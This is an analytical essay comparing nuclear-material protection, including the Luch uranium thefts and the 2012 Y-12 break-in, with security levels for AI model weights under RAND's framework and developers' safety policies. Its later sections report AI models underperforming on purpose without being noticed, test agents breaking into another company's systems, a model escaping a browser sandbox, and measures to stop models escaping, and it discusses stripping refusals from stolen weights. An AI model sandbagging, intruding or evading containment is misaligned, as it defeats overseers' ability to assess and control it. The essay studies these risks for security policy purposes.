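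Smirnov took a little at a time, on 25 to 30 occasions according to *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. PBS Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, an interview whose title gets his first name wrong, gives the usual amount as 50 to 70 g. He took it while his colleagues were on smoking breaks, and the doors had no detectors. Laboratory procedures also allowed for the "irretrievable loss" of some uranium during processing. PBS reports that the thefts left no trace in the plant's records, and that he wanted the money for a stove and a refrigerator.

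The institute's security did not catch him. Police arrested him in October 1992 on suspicion of stealing equipment and only then found the uranium, according to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*. He had no particular buyer. In March 1993 a court convicted him and sentenced him to three years' probation.

### Small losses and the total held

At 90 percent enrichment, 1.5 kg of uranium contains 1.35 kg of uranium-235, which is Category II in the IAEA table. The 50 g taken in a single theft contained about 45 g of uranium-235, which is Category III. But a site's protection category depends on what the site holds, and thefts of this size barely change that. A site with 50 kg of uranium-235 in HEU is still Category I after losing 1.35 kg. The guards, fences and alarms stay the same, and the category gives staff no reason to look for the missing material.

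The US Department of Energy's roll-up rules add up material across several rooms. At Luch, someone needed to add up losses over several months.

That is a job for material accounting. At regular intervals, the operator measures its stock and compares the result with its records:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments and measured waste − closing stock

Because measurements and records are imperfect, the measured amount of nuclear material rarely matches the recorded amount exactly, even when none is missing. Sealed, numbered containers in a vault are easy to count, but a laboratory that works with loose material has to weigh and sample it, and every measurement has some error. The operator can't treat each small discrepancy as a theft, so a loss of 50 g can easily go unnoticed.

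Repeated thefts should be easier to notice if someone adds up the monthly results. Suppose the monthly figure for missing material has a standard error of 200 g, and an employee takes 300 g a month, about the average rate at Luch. After one month, the loss is 1.5 times the standard error. Chance alone would produce an apparent loss that large about once in 15 months. After five months, the loss is 1,500 g, but the standard error of the total is about 447 g (200 × √5) because random errors partly cancel out. The loss is now 3.4 times the standard error, and an apparent loss that large would hardly ever occur by chance.

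The calculation assumes that the errors are random. A scale that always reads slightly low produces the same steady pattern as repeated theft, so an operator also has to check its instruments. The method fails altogether if the missing material never enters the calculation. A laboratory that measures its scrap and residues can find out whether a processing loss happened. If it accepts a fixed percentage as lost, it can't distinguish theft from waste within that percentage. Smirnov kept the stolen uranium in his flat, and the laboratory's books could still be in order because his thefts fell within the permitted loss.

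Weak records helped other thieves too. A Russian account of a prosecutors' review, published by PBS, reports about ten criminal cases of nuclear theft in four years. It attributes them to gaps in accounting and storage, including a "kilogram unit of measure", which suggests that some records were too coarse to show a loss of a few dozen grams.

#### Checks on people

Even good accounting reveals a theft only after it has happened. If a site counted its material every two months, as the Department of Energy does, a thief could still have had weeks before the first count. A site therefore also needs measures that can stop or detect a theft as it happens, such as the two-person rule and detectors at the exits. At a plant that processes HEU, many employees have to handle the material directly, and a perimeter fence cannot protect it from them.

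Background checks are less reliable in a case like this. Smirnov was an established employee whose motive came from the inflation that followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, so a check when he was hired could not have revealed it. CSIS draws the lesson that national economic and political events can create insider threats, and that a good security culture makes colleagues more likely to report something odd. That is sensible, but colleagues will see little to report if they leave the room for cigarette breaks.

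The IAEA has a research project on measures against insiders at nuclear facilities, and it held three international training courses on the subject between August 2024 and May 2025, according to its *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025).

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for the US weapons programme. In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three protesters cut through three fences and defaced the outside of the site's Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility. A month later, the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General attributed the breach to "multiple system failures on several levels" in its *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

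#### The response

The guards received several sensor alarms immediately, but no officer went promptly to look. One officer inside the building checked with a type of camera that the rules did not allow for this purpose, and he missed the protesters, who were visible in the picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. When the protesters hammered on the wall, guards assumed they were maintenance workers.

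The first officer to arrive told investigators that he noticed the protesters only when they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered. He did not draw a weapon or secure the area, so a supervisor had to.

The fences at Y-12 did delay the protesters, but the delay was wasted because nobody was on the way.

#### Repairs

A fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. The Department of Energy required sites to start repairs on critical security equipment within 24 hours, but Y-12 had put its cameras in a lower category, so their repairs could wait. The Pantex weapons plant in Texas had classed its cameras as critical. NNSA, which oversees both sites, had set no deadline of its own. A senior contractor official at Y-12 first told investigators that the limit for critical repairs was 5 to 10 days, then admitted that repair times were only a goal.

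Routine tests checked whether a device was sending a signal but did not check all its functions. One function had failed that would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone if it had been working. Nobody knew how long it had been broken.

While equipment was out of order, Y-12 relied on "compensatory measures", such as sending an officer to look when an alarm went off. This is reasonable for a night or two, but a federal official said that cost could make the arrangement permanent. A senior NNSA official thought that these measures and frequent false alarms might have made the guards complacent.

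Money was part of the problem. In December 2011, NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget, and the guard contractor cut back its patrols. The site was also installing new technology under an $85 million improvement programme but had not hired more maintenance staff, so the existing staff delayed repairs while they installed it.

#### Oversight

One contractor ran the security equipment and another employed the guards. Since at least 2010, both had reported that the system worked as intended. NNSA's local office based its quarterly reports on the contractors' self-assessments, and NNSA based its high ratings on those reports. Senior officials considered Y-12 one of the better sites in the weapons complex.

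Contractor and federal officials also received a daily list of broken security equipment, but nobody had analysed whether the faults together left part of the site exposed.

Federal officials said they could not make the contractor hurry. NNSA had recently given contractors more responsibility for checking their own work. Under this system, as the officials understood it, they could not demand repairs once the contractor had identified a fault and put a compensatory measure in place. One said his instructions were to look at whether the contractor accomplished the mission, not how it did so.

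#### What changed

Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within 24 hours and repaired most of its critical equipment in the following weeks, although one repaired camera broke down again within days. It also took steps to reduce false alarms and began adding barriers around the building. NNSA put the guards under the contractor that ran the equipment, and asked that contractor to explain why it should keep its contract. NNSA also accepted all eight recommendations of the DOE Office of Inspector General, which included regular in-depth reviews of contractors' performance and checks on the accuracy of what they report.

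The first attempt to verify the improvements was compromised. On 29 August, the day before guards were due to take a written security test, an inspector found a copy in a patrol vehicle. The test and its answers had reached many of the guard contractor's employees, including captains and lieutenants, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012). Investigators found no evidence of an intention to cheat but doubted the testimony of employees who denied it. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report* on the incident, the email circulating the test had asked for comments on the questions without giving detailed instructions for protecting them. The inspectors had to rewrite the test.

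The site also dismissed a guard. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog group, argued in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* that he was the one person who had done his job, because he apprehended the protesters. That is hard to reconcile with the official account of the first officer's conduct. POGO's stronger argument is that one guard should not take the blame for broken cameras, thin patrols and years of flattering reports.

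New equipment did not solve the problem quickly either. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* cites a later Inspector General's report on improvements that cost more than $50 million. Project managers and outside experts had concluded that the systems needed "extensive reengineering".

### What traffickers have been caught with

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database starts in 1993, so it leaves out the Luch theft. States had reported 4,626 incidents by the end of 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Of these, 359 were connected, or probably connected, with trafficking or malicious use. About 14 percent of all incidents involved nuclear material of any kind. Most seizures of material that could be used in weapons involved gram quantities, and the last seizure measured in kilograms was in 1994.

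HEU and plutonium make up a very small share. For 1993 to 2018, the IAEA (2019) published the following counts, which exclude smoke detectors and the plutonium in neutron sources (small devices used mainly in industry):

| Type of incident | All incidents | HEU | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trafficking or malicious use, confirmed or likely | 285 | 12 | 2 |
| Intent unknown | 965 | 3 | 1 |
| Unconnected with trafficking or malicious use | 2,247 | 18 | 1 |

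The total is 37 cases out of 3,497, or about 1 percent, and some of the HEU was contamination in scrap metal. A year later, the trafficking figures for HEU and plutonium were still 12 and 2, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*. States reported three new trafficking cases for 2024, none involving either material, according to *IAEAのインシデント及び不正取引データベース(ITDB)に係る2025年版ファクトシートの概要*, a summary by Japan's atomic energy research agency, JAEA.

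The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material* lists some of the best-known amounts from the 1990s, which can be compared with the category limits: about 100 g of HEU found in a bank vault in Vilnius, Lithuania, and 1.8 kg that two Russian naval servicemen stole from a base.

| Material | Uranium-235 | Category of that amount |
|---|---|---|
| One theft at Luch, 50 g | 45 g | III |
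| All the Luch thefts, 1.5 kg | 1.35 kg | II |
| Vilnius, about 100 g | 20 to 100 g, depending on enrichment | III |
| Russian naval base, 1.8 kg | 0.36 to 1.8 kg, depending on enrichment | II if enriched above about 56 percent, otherwise III |

All of these amounts are far below the Category I limit of 5 kg, and seizures of a few grams fall below the table's lowest category. Category I stores may still have been insecure. The IAEA notes that in some cases the seized material seemed to be a sample from a larger unsecured stockpile, so a 20 g sample could come from a site with tonnes.

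The database also contains only what states choose to report. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An undiscovered theft cannot appear, and Smirnov's might have stayed undiscovered if the police had not suspected him of something else.

Atomic Archive gives an older IAEA count of 17 trafficking cases with highly enriched uranium or plutonium by the end of 2001, more than half of them from 1993 to 1995. That timing fits the poor security and economic crisis in the former Soviet Union. The later decline could reflect better protection, better pay or less reporting, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

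### Poor application or misplaced confidence

The two cases can be read as showing that the tiers are sound and the sites applied them badly. At Luch, an employee was repeatedly alone with HEU and could carry it out through doors without detectors. Current IAEA recommendations for Category I address both weaknesses by calling for constant surveillance and searches. At Y-12, the guards broke existing rules on cameras, and the site treated equipment as less important than Pantex did. Because Pantex has a similar mission, it is hard to blame the category for Y-12's worse choice.

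This reading can explain away any failure, because every break-in involves somebody doing something wrong, and a defender of the tiers can always blame poor application of the standard. If the best-funded sites regularly fail to apply a standard, it needs a better way to reveal those failures.

The other reading is that a high category encourages officials to trust a site because it has the required equipment, staff and paperwork. The DOE Office of Inspector General described an unjustified confidence in Y-12's security that may have led to complacency. It lists a 2006 report that Y-12 had built 90 concrete security barriers whose openings for the guards' weapons were too small for the weapons' sights. Counting the barriers would not have revealed this defect. In 2005, investigators found that guards in Oak Ridge spent about 40 percent less time on combat refresher training than the plan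 required, while the records gave the planned hours as actual hours.

Federal officials at Y-12 believed they were supposed to care about results and leave the methods to the contractor. This is close to what advocates of performance-based regulation recommend, so the failure was not simply a case of too much attention to rules. The officials also let the contractor measure the results. The site had neither an independently verified checklist nor a realistic test of the whole system, either of which would have caught the broken camera.

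Partial tests can add to the false confidence. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, a Department of Energy assessment indicated that Y-12's systems were very likely to detect an intruder. The alarms did go off in July, but the assessment had covered only the alarm system, not how the guards would respond.

On this evidence, the first reading better explains what went wrong on the night of the Y-12 break-in, and the second better explains why the site's problems lasted so long. Luch fits the first reading better, except that its accounting rules treated missing HEU as a normal loss. Neither case gives much reason to change the masses in the table, because lowering the Category I limit from 5 kg to 4 kg would not have repaired cameras or put detectors on doors.

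A comparison across many sites would be better evidence than two failures. Sites with clean inspection records should do clearly better in force-on-force exercises than sites with many violations if poor application is the main problem, but only about as well if compliance mainly produces confidence. Y-12 would have been in the group with clean records until July 2012.

Little of the necessary information is public. US law requires the NRC to report to Congress every year on its mock attacks, partly in unclassified form. Most of these exercises take place at power reactors, where the mock attackers attempt sabotage. The NRC regulates only two Category I fuel plants, so even complete results from them would be a small sample.

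A 2004 report by the DOE Office of Inspector General found that two Y-12 guards had seen computer simulations of four scenarios before a performance test. Investigators also received information about improper conduct in tests at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s. Good scores are weak evidence of security if the guards know the scenarios in advance, so outsiders need to design the scenarios and keep them secret.

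Force-on-force exercises would not have exposed Smirnov. The useful test for that kind of theft is for managers to secretly arrange a small loss and see whether the accounting staff notice it, and how many weeks they take.

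## Security levels for AI model weights

The weights of an AI model, often hundreds of billions of numbers, are ordinary computer files. A thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the stocktaking that could have exposed the thefts at Luch would find nothing missing. Anyone with the files and suitable computers can run or change the model without paying to train it, and the developer can no longer control how they use it.

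Several developers now apply the graded approach to model weights, protecting them more heavily as the models become more capable of causing harm. Like nuclear regulators, they need a way to sort what they protect by how dangerous it is, and a description of the attackers that the protection has to defeat. Nuclear regulators use the category table for sorting material and the design basis threat for describing attackers. The developers wrote their own criteria for sorting models and took much of their description of attackers from RAND, a US research institute.

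### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, divides attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defines a security level for each class. A summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, puts the number of distinct ways to steal weights at 38. The report estimates how feasible each would be for each class of attacker.

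| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the operation | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic precautions, such as strong log-ins and software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Good general company security, applied consistently |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, checks on insiders, outside teams that test the defences |
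| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million | More isolation, and hardware that protects the weights even while the model is running |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated networks, and physical limits on how fast data can leave |

The levels are a form of performance-based regulation, because each is defined by the attackers it should stop. The security measures listed for each level are only preliminary benchmarks, so a company that adopted everything listed for SL3 would still have to test whether a criminal syndicate could get in. A nuclear regulator keeps the details of its design basis threat secret, but RAND could publish its descriptions of attackers in full because they are generic and don't reveal any particular site's defences.

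Nevo and colleagues judged that SL5 was not yet possible in 2024 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. It is difficult partly because the weights are always in use, whereas plutonium can sit in a vault for years between inspections. A developer earns money from a model by running it on thousands of chips for millions of customers, while its researchers keep modifying it. These uses require connections through which the weights could be stolen.

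### What followed the report

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the top level into requirements for an AI data centre. It is designed so that developers can update it and so that it interferes as little as possible with their work. It defines SL5 cautiously, as security that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states.

RAND has also extended the method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal them and proposes five more levels. A company can keep its weights in a few places, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a short conversation can pass one on. The nuclear equivalent is weapon design information, which governments protect through secrecy laws rather than the category table.

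The idea of linking security to capability spread quickly among developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the published policies of 12 companies. Most of the policies describe dangerous capabilities that would require stronger protection. Such policies also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

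### Four current policies

Four documents show how the link worked in late 2026. Three are company policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The fourth is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act.

| | Trigger | Required security | Who decides | If security lags |
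|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds, for example for help with chemical or biological weapons | Protections adopted in 2025, plus goals in a public roadmap | Company leaders, with outside review of some risk reports | No automatic pause |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels, with Tracked Capability Levels in some areas | A level modelled on RAND's, depending on the capability | Company leaders | The company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
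| OpenAI | High and Critical thresholds in three areas | A published list for High, and a standard still to be specified for Critical | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | No release at High, no further development at Critical |
| EU Code | "Systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Enough to stop the attackers named in the company's own security goal | The company, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office | The AI Office can demand changes and impose fines |

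#### Anthropic

Anthropic's early policies came closest to the nuclear model. They set AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own security standard, and the company promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before that level's protections were ready. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards are in place.

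Anthropic first applied the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started preparing the protections earlier, although its previous model did not need them. That same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to stop. A nuclear regulator can also narrow the design basis threat, but the company paying for the guards cannot do so on its own.

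Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. The company now publishes risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version includes an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

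The argument is partly right about theft. If two companies have equally capable models, a thief will target the one with weaker security, so heavy spending by the other does little to prevent the capability from being stolen. But the same is true of two plutonium stores, and regulators respond by setting a minimum standard for both. Without such a regulator, any company could use Anthropic's reasoning to excuse its security as long as one competitor's was worse.

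#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels more directly than any other company. The February 2025 version of its framework recommended security roughly at SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. It recommended SL3 for a model that greatly accelerated AI research and SL4 for one that could automate it.

This order makes more sense as a guess about who would want each model than as a ranking of harm, since a biological attack could kill far more people than a faster research programme. Major governments have the strongest reason to steal an automated AI researcher, so that model needs protection against them. A model that helps beginners make a known pathogen is most useful to small groups, and SL2 should keep many of them out. But a more capable thief could steal this model and sell it or put it online.

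Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, introduced a stricter standard called "Security Level 2+". An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports this change but argues that the new governance section lacks detail and leaves too much to internal judgement. Google DeepMind (2025) has said that it applies some protections before a model reaches a threshold and ends its assessments with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

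#### OpenAI

OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, for example, a model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets is High, and one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help is Critical.

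The controls for a High model include layered defences, strict limits on access, approval of important changes by more than one person, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. OpenAI refers to general security standards such as ISO 27001 and does not say which of RAND's attackers the controls should stop. The published framework lists no controls for Critical models and requires a halt to further development until the company has specified a standard. The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

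An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive appoints its members, directly or through a delegate, and makes the final decision. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

#### The EU Code

The Code requires each signatory to state which attackers its security should stop, given what its models can do, and then to meet that goal, rather than setting fixed security levels. It is the only one of the four arrangements with an outside authority that can punish a failure, because the AI Office has been able to fine companies under the AI Act since August 2026.

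OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Code and a similar California law. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The protections listed for unreleased weights include encryption, approval by several people and detailed access logs. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not state how capable an attacker these measures could defeat.

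### One model under its developer's policy

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra was the first that the company put at Critical, so it shows what happens at the top of the scale.

When OpenAI published the current framework in April 2025, it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra. The test results were only a few days old. OpenAI strengthened its protection of the weights, including their encryption, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

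Some training had already stopped for another reason. During an earlier test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The company estimated that the monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

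Much of this effort was meant to prevent models from escaping, rather than to prevent theft. Nuclear security has no equivalent, since plutonium cannot act to defeat the measures that contain it. Preventing escape and preventing theft overlap, because a network that stops a model from reaching the internet also makes it harder for an intruder to send out a copy of the weights.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws. While working on that test, Astra also found and used two unknown flaws. Experts also saw it break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of an operating system. The company judged its safeguards sufficient and released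 the model two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company had encrypted the saved versions of the model and restricted access to them.

OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified a Critical standard. Whether OpenAI complied depends on how one reads "halt", because it stopped the work that did not meet its new requirements but continued smaller-scale training and testing. It could reasonably argue that those requirements were the standard, but on 18 August it was still promising to revise the framework. OpenAI has also not said in its announcements which attackers the new protections should defeat, so outsiders cannot tell whether the protection of Astra's weights is closer to SL3 or SL4.

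Under the policy, OpenAI delayed a commercially important model, at what it called great cost, acting on a suspicion before it had proof. But the policy left every important decision to OpenAI, which wanted to release the model. The release came 27 days after the first announcement, which left very little time for anyone else to examine the security.

### Comparison with the nuclear categories

#### Measuring the trigger

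Two laboratories that weigh the same plutonium will get the same category, but the result of an AI capability test depends on who runs it, with what tools and for how long. OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound because users may later find ways to get more out of a model. It starts with automated tests that have pre-set warning scores, can follow them with more expensive work by experts, and then judges all the evidence together.

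A model can also score badly on purpose. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform without being noticed, it succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined to break its rules than earlier models were, but the result makes a low score weaker evidence of safety than a low reading on a scale.

A nuclear operator knows the enrichment and mass of a delivery in advance, and the regulator approves the security plan before the material arrives. An AI developer learns what a model can do by testing it, when the weights are already on the company's servers. The practical answer is to protect the model as if it had passed the next threshold before tests have settled whether it has, as Anthropic did with ASL-3.

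The EU uses a trigger that is easier to measure and known in advance, the amount of computation used in training. But training methods keep improving, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations today can do much more than one trained with the same amount a few years ago, whereas two kilograms of plutonium are as dangerous now as they were in 1975.

Capability thresholds have the same problem as the 20 percent enrichment line for uranium, because a tiny difference greatly changes the required protection. The problem is somewhat smaller for AI models because capability tests are imprecise, so a careful company will treat a borderline model as if it had crossed the threshold.

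#### Copying

Several nuclear rules for less dangerous material rely on delaying the thief and recovering the material later. Police can sometimes recover stolen uranium, as they did from Smirnov, but they can't be confident that they have recovered every copy of a stolen file. Delaying a thief protects model weights only until the copy is complete, so every security level has to aim to prevent theft, a goal nuclear regulators reserve for Category I.

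The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which would take about 22 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second, but only 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Like a heavy door, a strict limit on outgoing data gives guards time to respond to an alarm. Anthropic has used such limits since 2025, and RAND recommends physical ones for SL5. They are useless if nobody responds to the alarm, as at Y-12, and they don't stop an employee from leaving with a storage drive.

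#### Partial holdings

Security levels for AI model weights do not need a formula like the IAEA's for mixed holdings of nuclear material. Nuclear material from different places can be added together, but a thief cannot combine half of one model's weights with half of another's or make a dangerous model out of ten weak ones.

Someone who copies a small part of a model's weights each day will eventually have all of them, much as Smirnov collected uranium in amounts too small to notice. A developer therefore has to add up outgoing data over weeks and months.

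The bigger difference is that every copy of a model is complete. Splitting 10 kg of plutonium among five sites limits the loss from any one theft to 2 kg, but a company that runs its model in five data centres has the whole model in each, so the model is only as secure as the least secure centre. Saved versions from late in training may be nearly as valuable as the finished model. Smaller models derived from a dangerous one are harder to classify, and OpenAI tests them again if they are much more capable than expected.

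#### How fast thresholds age

The masses in the IAEA table have hardly changed since the 1970s, but Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework in less than two years, and OpenAI went from having no Critical model to releasing one in under 17 months. Some thresholds will also mean less each year because their baselines are fixed in the past. OpenAI defines High capability in biology by comparison with the tools available in 2021, and in AI research by comparison with its own staff's productivity in 2024.

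RAND's classes assume that a harder operation needs more skilled people, but a model like Astra can do some of the work of a skilled team. If criminals get such models, a syndicate might be able to do what only a state agency could do in 2024, and protection that met SL3 then would no longer stop the syndicate. Defenders also benefit, and OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. Nobody knows which side will gain more, so there is good reason to retest defences often and to be wary of a security level that a company reached two years ago.

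#### Openly released models

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Once a model is openly available, securing another with the same abilities does little good. The Code therefore exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is available for download.

OpenAI has a similar but narrower rule. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would have to announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

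Nuclear regulators have never needed a rule for material that its owner gives to the public, because no owner does this with plutonium. Used reactor fuel becomes easier to steal as it ages and its radiation fades, whereas the weights of an AI model usually become less worth stealing as other developers catch up. A developer may need very strong protection for a year or two, while a plutonium store needs it for as long as the plutonium exists.

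Deciding when two models are equally dangerous is difficult. An open model could match a secret one on general tests and still be much worse at the task that made the secret model dangerous, so the two should be compared on the capability that triggered the protection.

#### Inspection

A nuclear regulator can visit without notice, order changes and withdraw a licence. Most checks on AI companies happen at the company's invitation. OpenAI, for example, pays auditors to check its controls against general standards.

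OpenAI has also begun to let outside researchers work on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors and sets out rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Like an IAEA advisory mission, the assessments take place only by invitation. But the assessors study how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, so their reports may reveal little about whether a foreign intelligence agency could steal the weights.

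The gap would matter most after a break-in. If outsiders got into a developer's business systems and the company said its weights were safe on separate, better protected ones, the public could only take the company's word for it. A regulator with its own inspectors could check the claim.

### What would count as attractiveness

The US Department of Energy assigns a lower protection category to material that a thief could not easily use. The nearest equivalent for a model would be anything that makes a stolen copy less useful.

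A model's category should depend on what it can do without safeguards, even if it has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of OpenAI's tests that used tricks to get harmful help with hacking, up from 59 percent for its predecessor. But someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, with a tiny fraction of the effort of the original training. OpenAI's other safeguards, such as monitoring accounts and blocking suspicious requests, run on its own systems and are not part of the weights file. When OpenAI assesses capabilities, it roughly tests what a model can do without safeguards by using a version that hardly ever refuses.

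Companies often keep such versions for research. They are slightly more attractive to a thief than the public model because they save a step, but the difference is more like the one between two kinds of pure metal than the one between metal and waste.

Hardware is a better candidate. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs a terabyte of memory, which is more than an ordinary laptop has. A single server with eight modern AI chips can hold about 1.5 terabytes, and a company can buy or rent one. Needing this hardware would stop an amateur, but it is unlikely to stop a criminal syndicate and would certainly not stop a state. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for someone who wants to run thousands of copies at once, for example to automate AI research. A classification could take into account how much computing power a thief would need to cause the harm in question, but these estimates would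 need regular updates as chips improve.

Encrypting model weights should not lower the security level they require. An encrypted file is useless without the key, but the key exists somewhere in the company, and a thief may get both. Wilkey and Crawford similarly argued that a strong container does not make the nuclear material inside it less attractive.

A saved version from early in training could reasonably have a lower security level, since it may have few of the finished model's abilities and would be expensive to finish training. It is probably the closest parallel to low-grade nuclear material. A company can check the early version's abilities by running the same tests on it as on the finished model.

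### The debate over the nuclear comparison

The best-known argument for the comparison is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA. Above a threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority would inspect systems, require audits and set levels of security.

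The comparison overstates the IAEA's power, because the agency cannot enforce physical protection. An authority that could impose security levels on AI companies would be stronger than anything that exists for plutonium. It would also have to measure capability, which requires giving inspectors access to the model, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. A body that only wrote recommendations and sent experts on request would be closer to the IAEA. It could still be useful if governments made its recommendations binding, as they did with INFCIRC/225.

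In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued instead that governments should keep AI chips and model weights away from terrorists and other dangerous groups, much as they do with the materials for weapons of mass destruction. The comparison fits chips better than weights, because chips are physical, few companies can make the best ones, and a government can count them. But chip controls mainly limit who can train a powerful model. A thief who has the weights needs far fewer chips to run the model, so the weights still need protection.

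In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against relying on nonproliferation for AI. They reasoned that more people can build their own models as models get cheaper to build, and that a policy that depends on keeping a capability secret fails completely once the secret gets out. They preferred making society more resilient, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks and epidemics.

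Probably no capability will stay secret for long, but security can be worthwhile even if it only delays the spread. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers at first and planned to give defenders wider access next, so that they could find flaws before attackers did. That plan fails if a criminal group copies the weights in the first week. The value of the delay depends on what people do with the extra months, and they may do very little.

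RAND describes algorithmic insights as far harder to contain than model weights, which suggests another objection to expensive security for weights. If a foreign laboratory can learn the important techniques from a few conversations, guarding the weights may only force it to spend money on training its own model. This objection is serious when the laboratory's government has plenty of chips.

Knowing how to train a leading model is less useful to attackers who can't afford the computers, just as general knowledge of how a nuclear weapon works is less useful without plutonium. Stolen weights let a small group skip the most expensive step, so protecting them is most worthwhile against criminals and terrorists. RAND's middle levels are meant to stop such attackers, and a company that took them seriously could achieve them. SL5 costs far more and is meant to stop the governments most likely to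 have another way to get a similar model.
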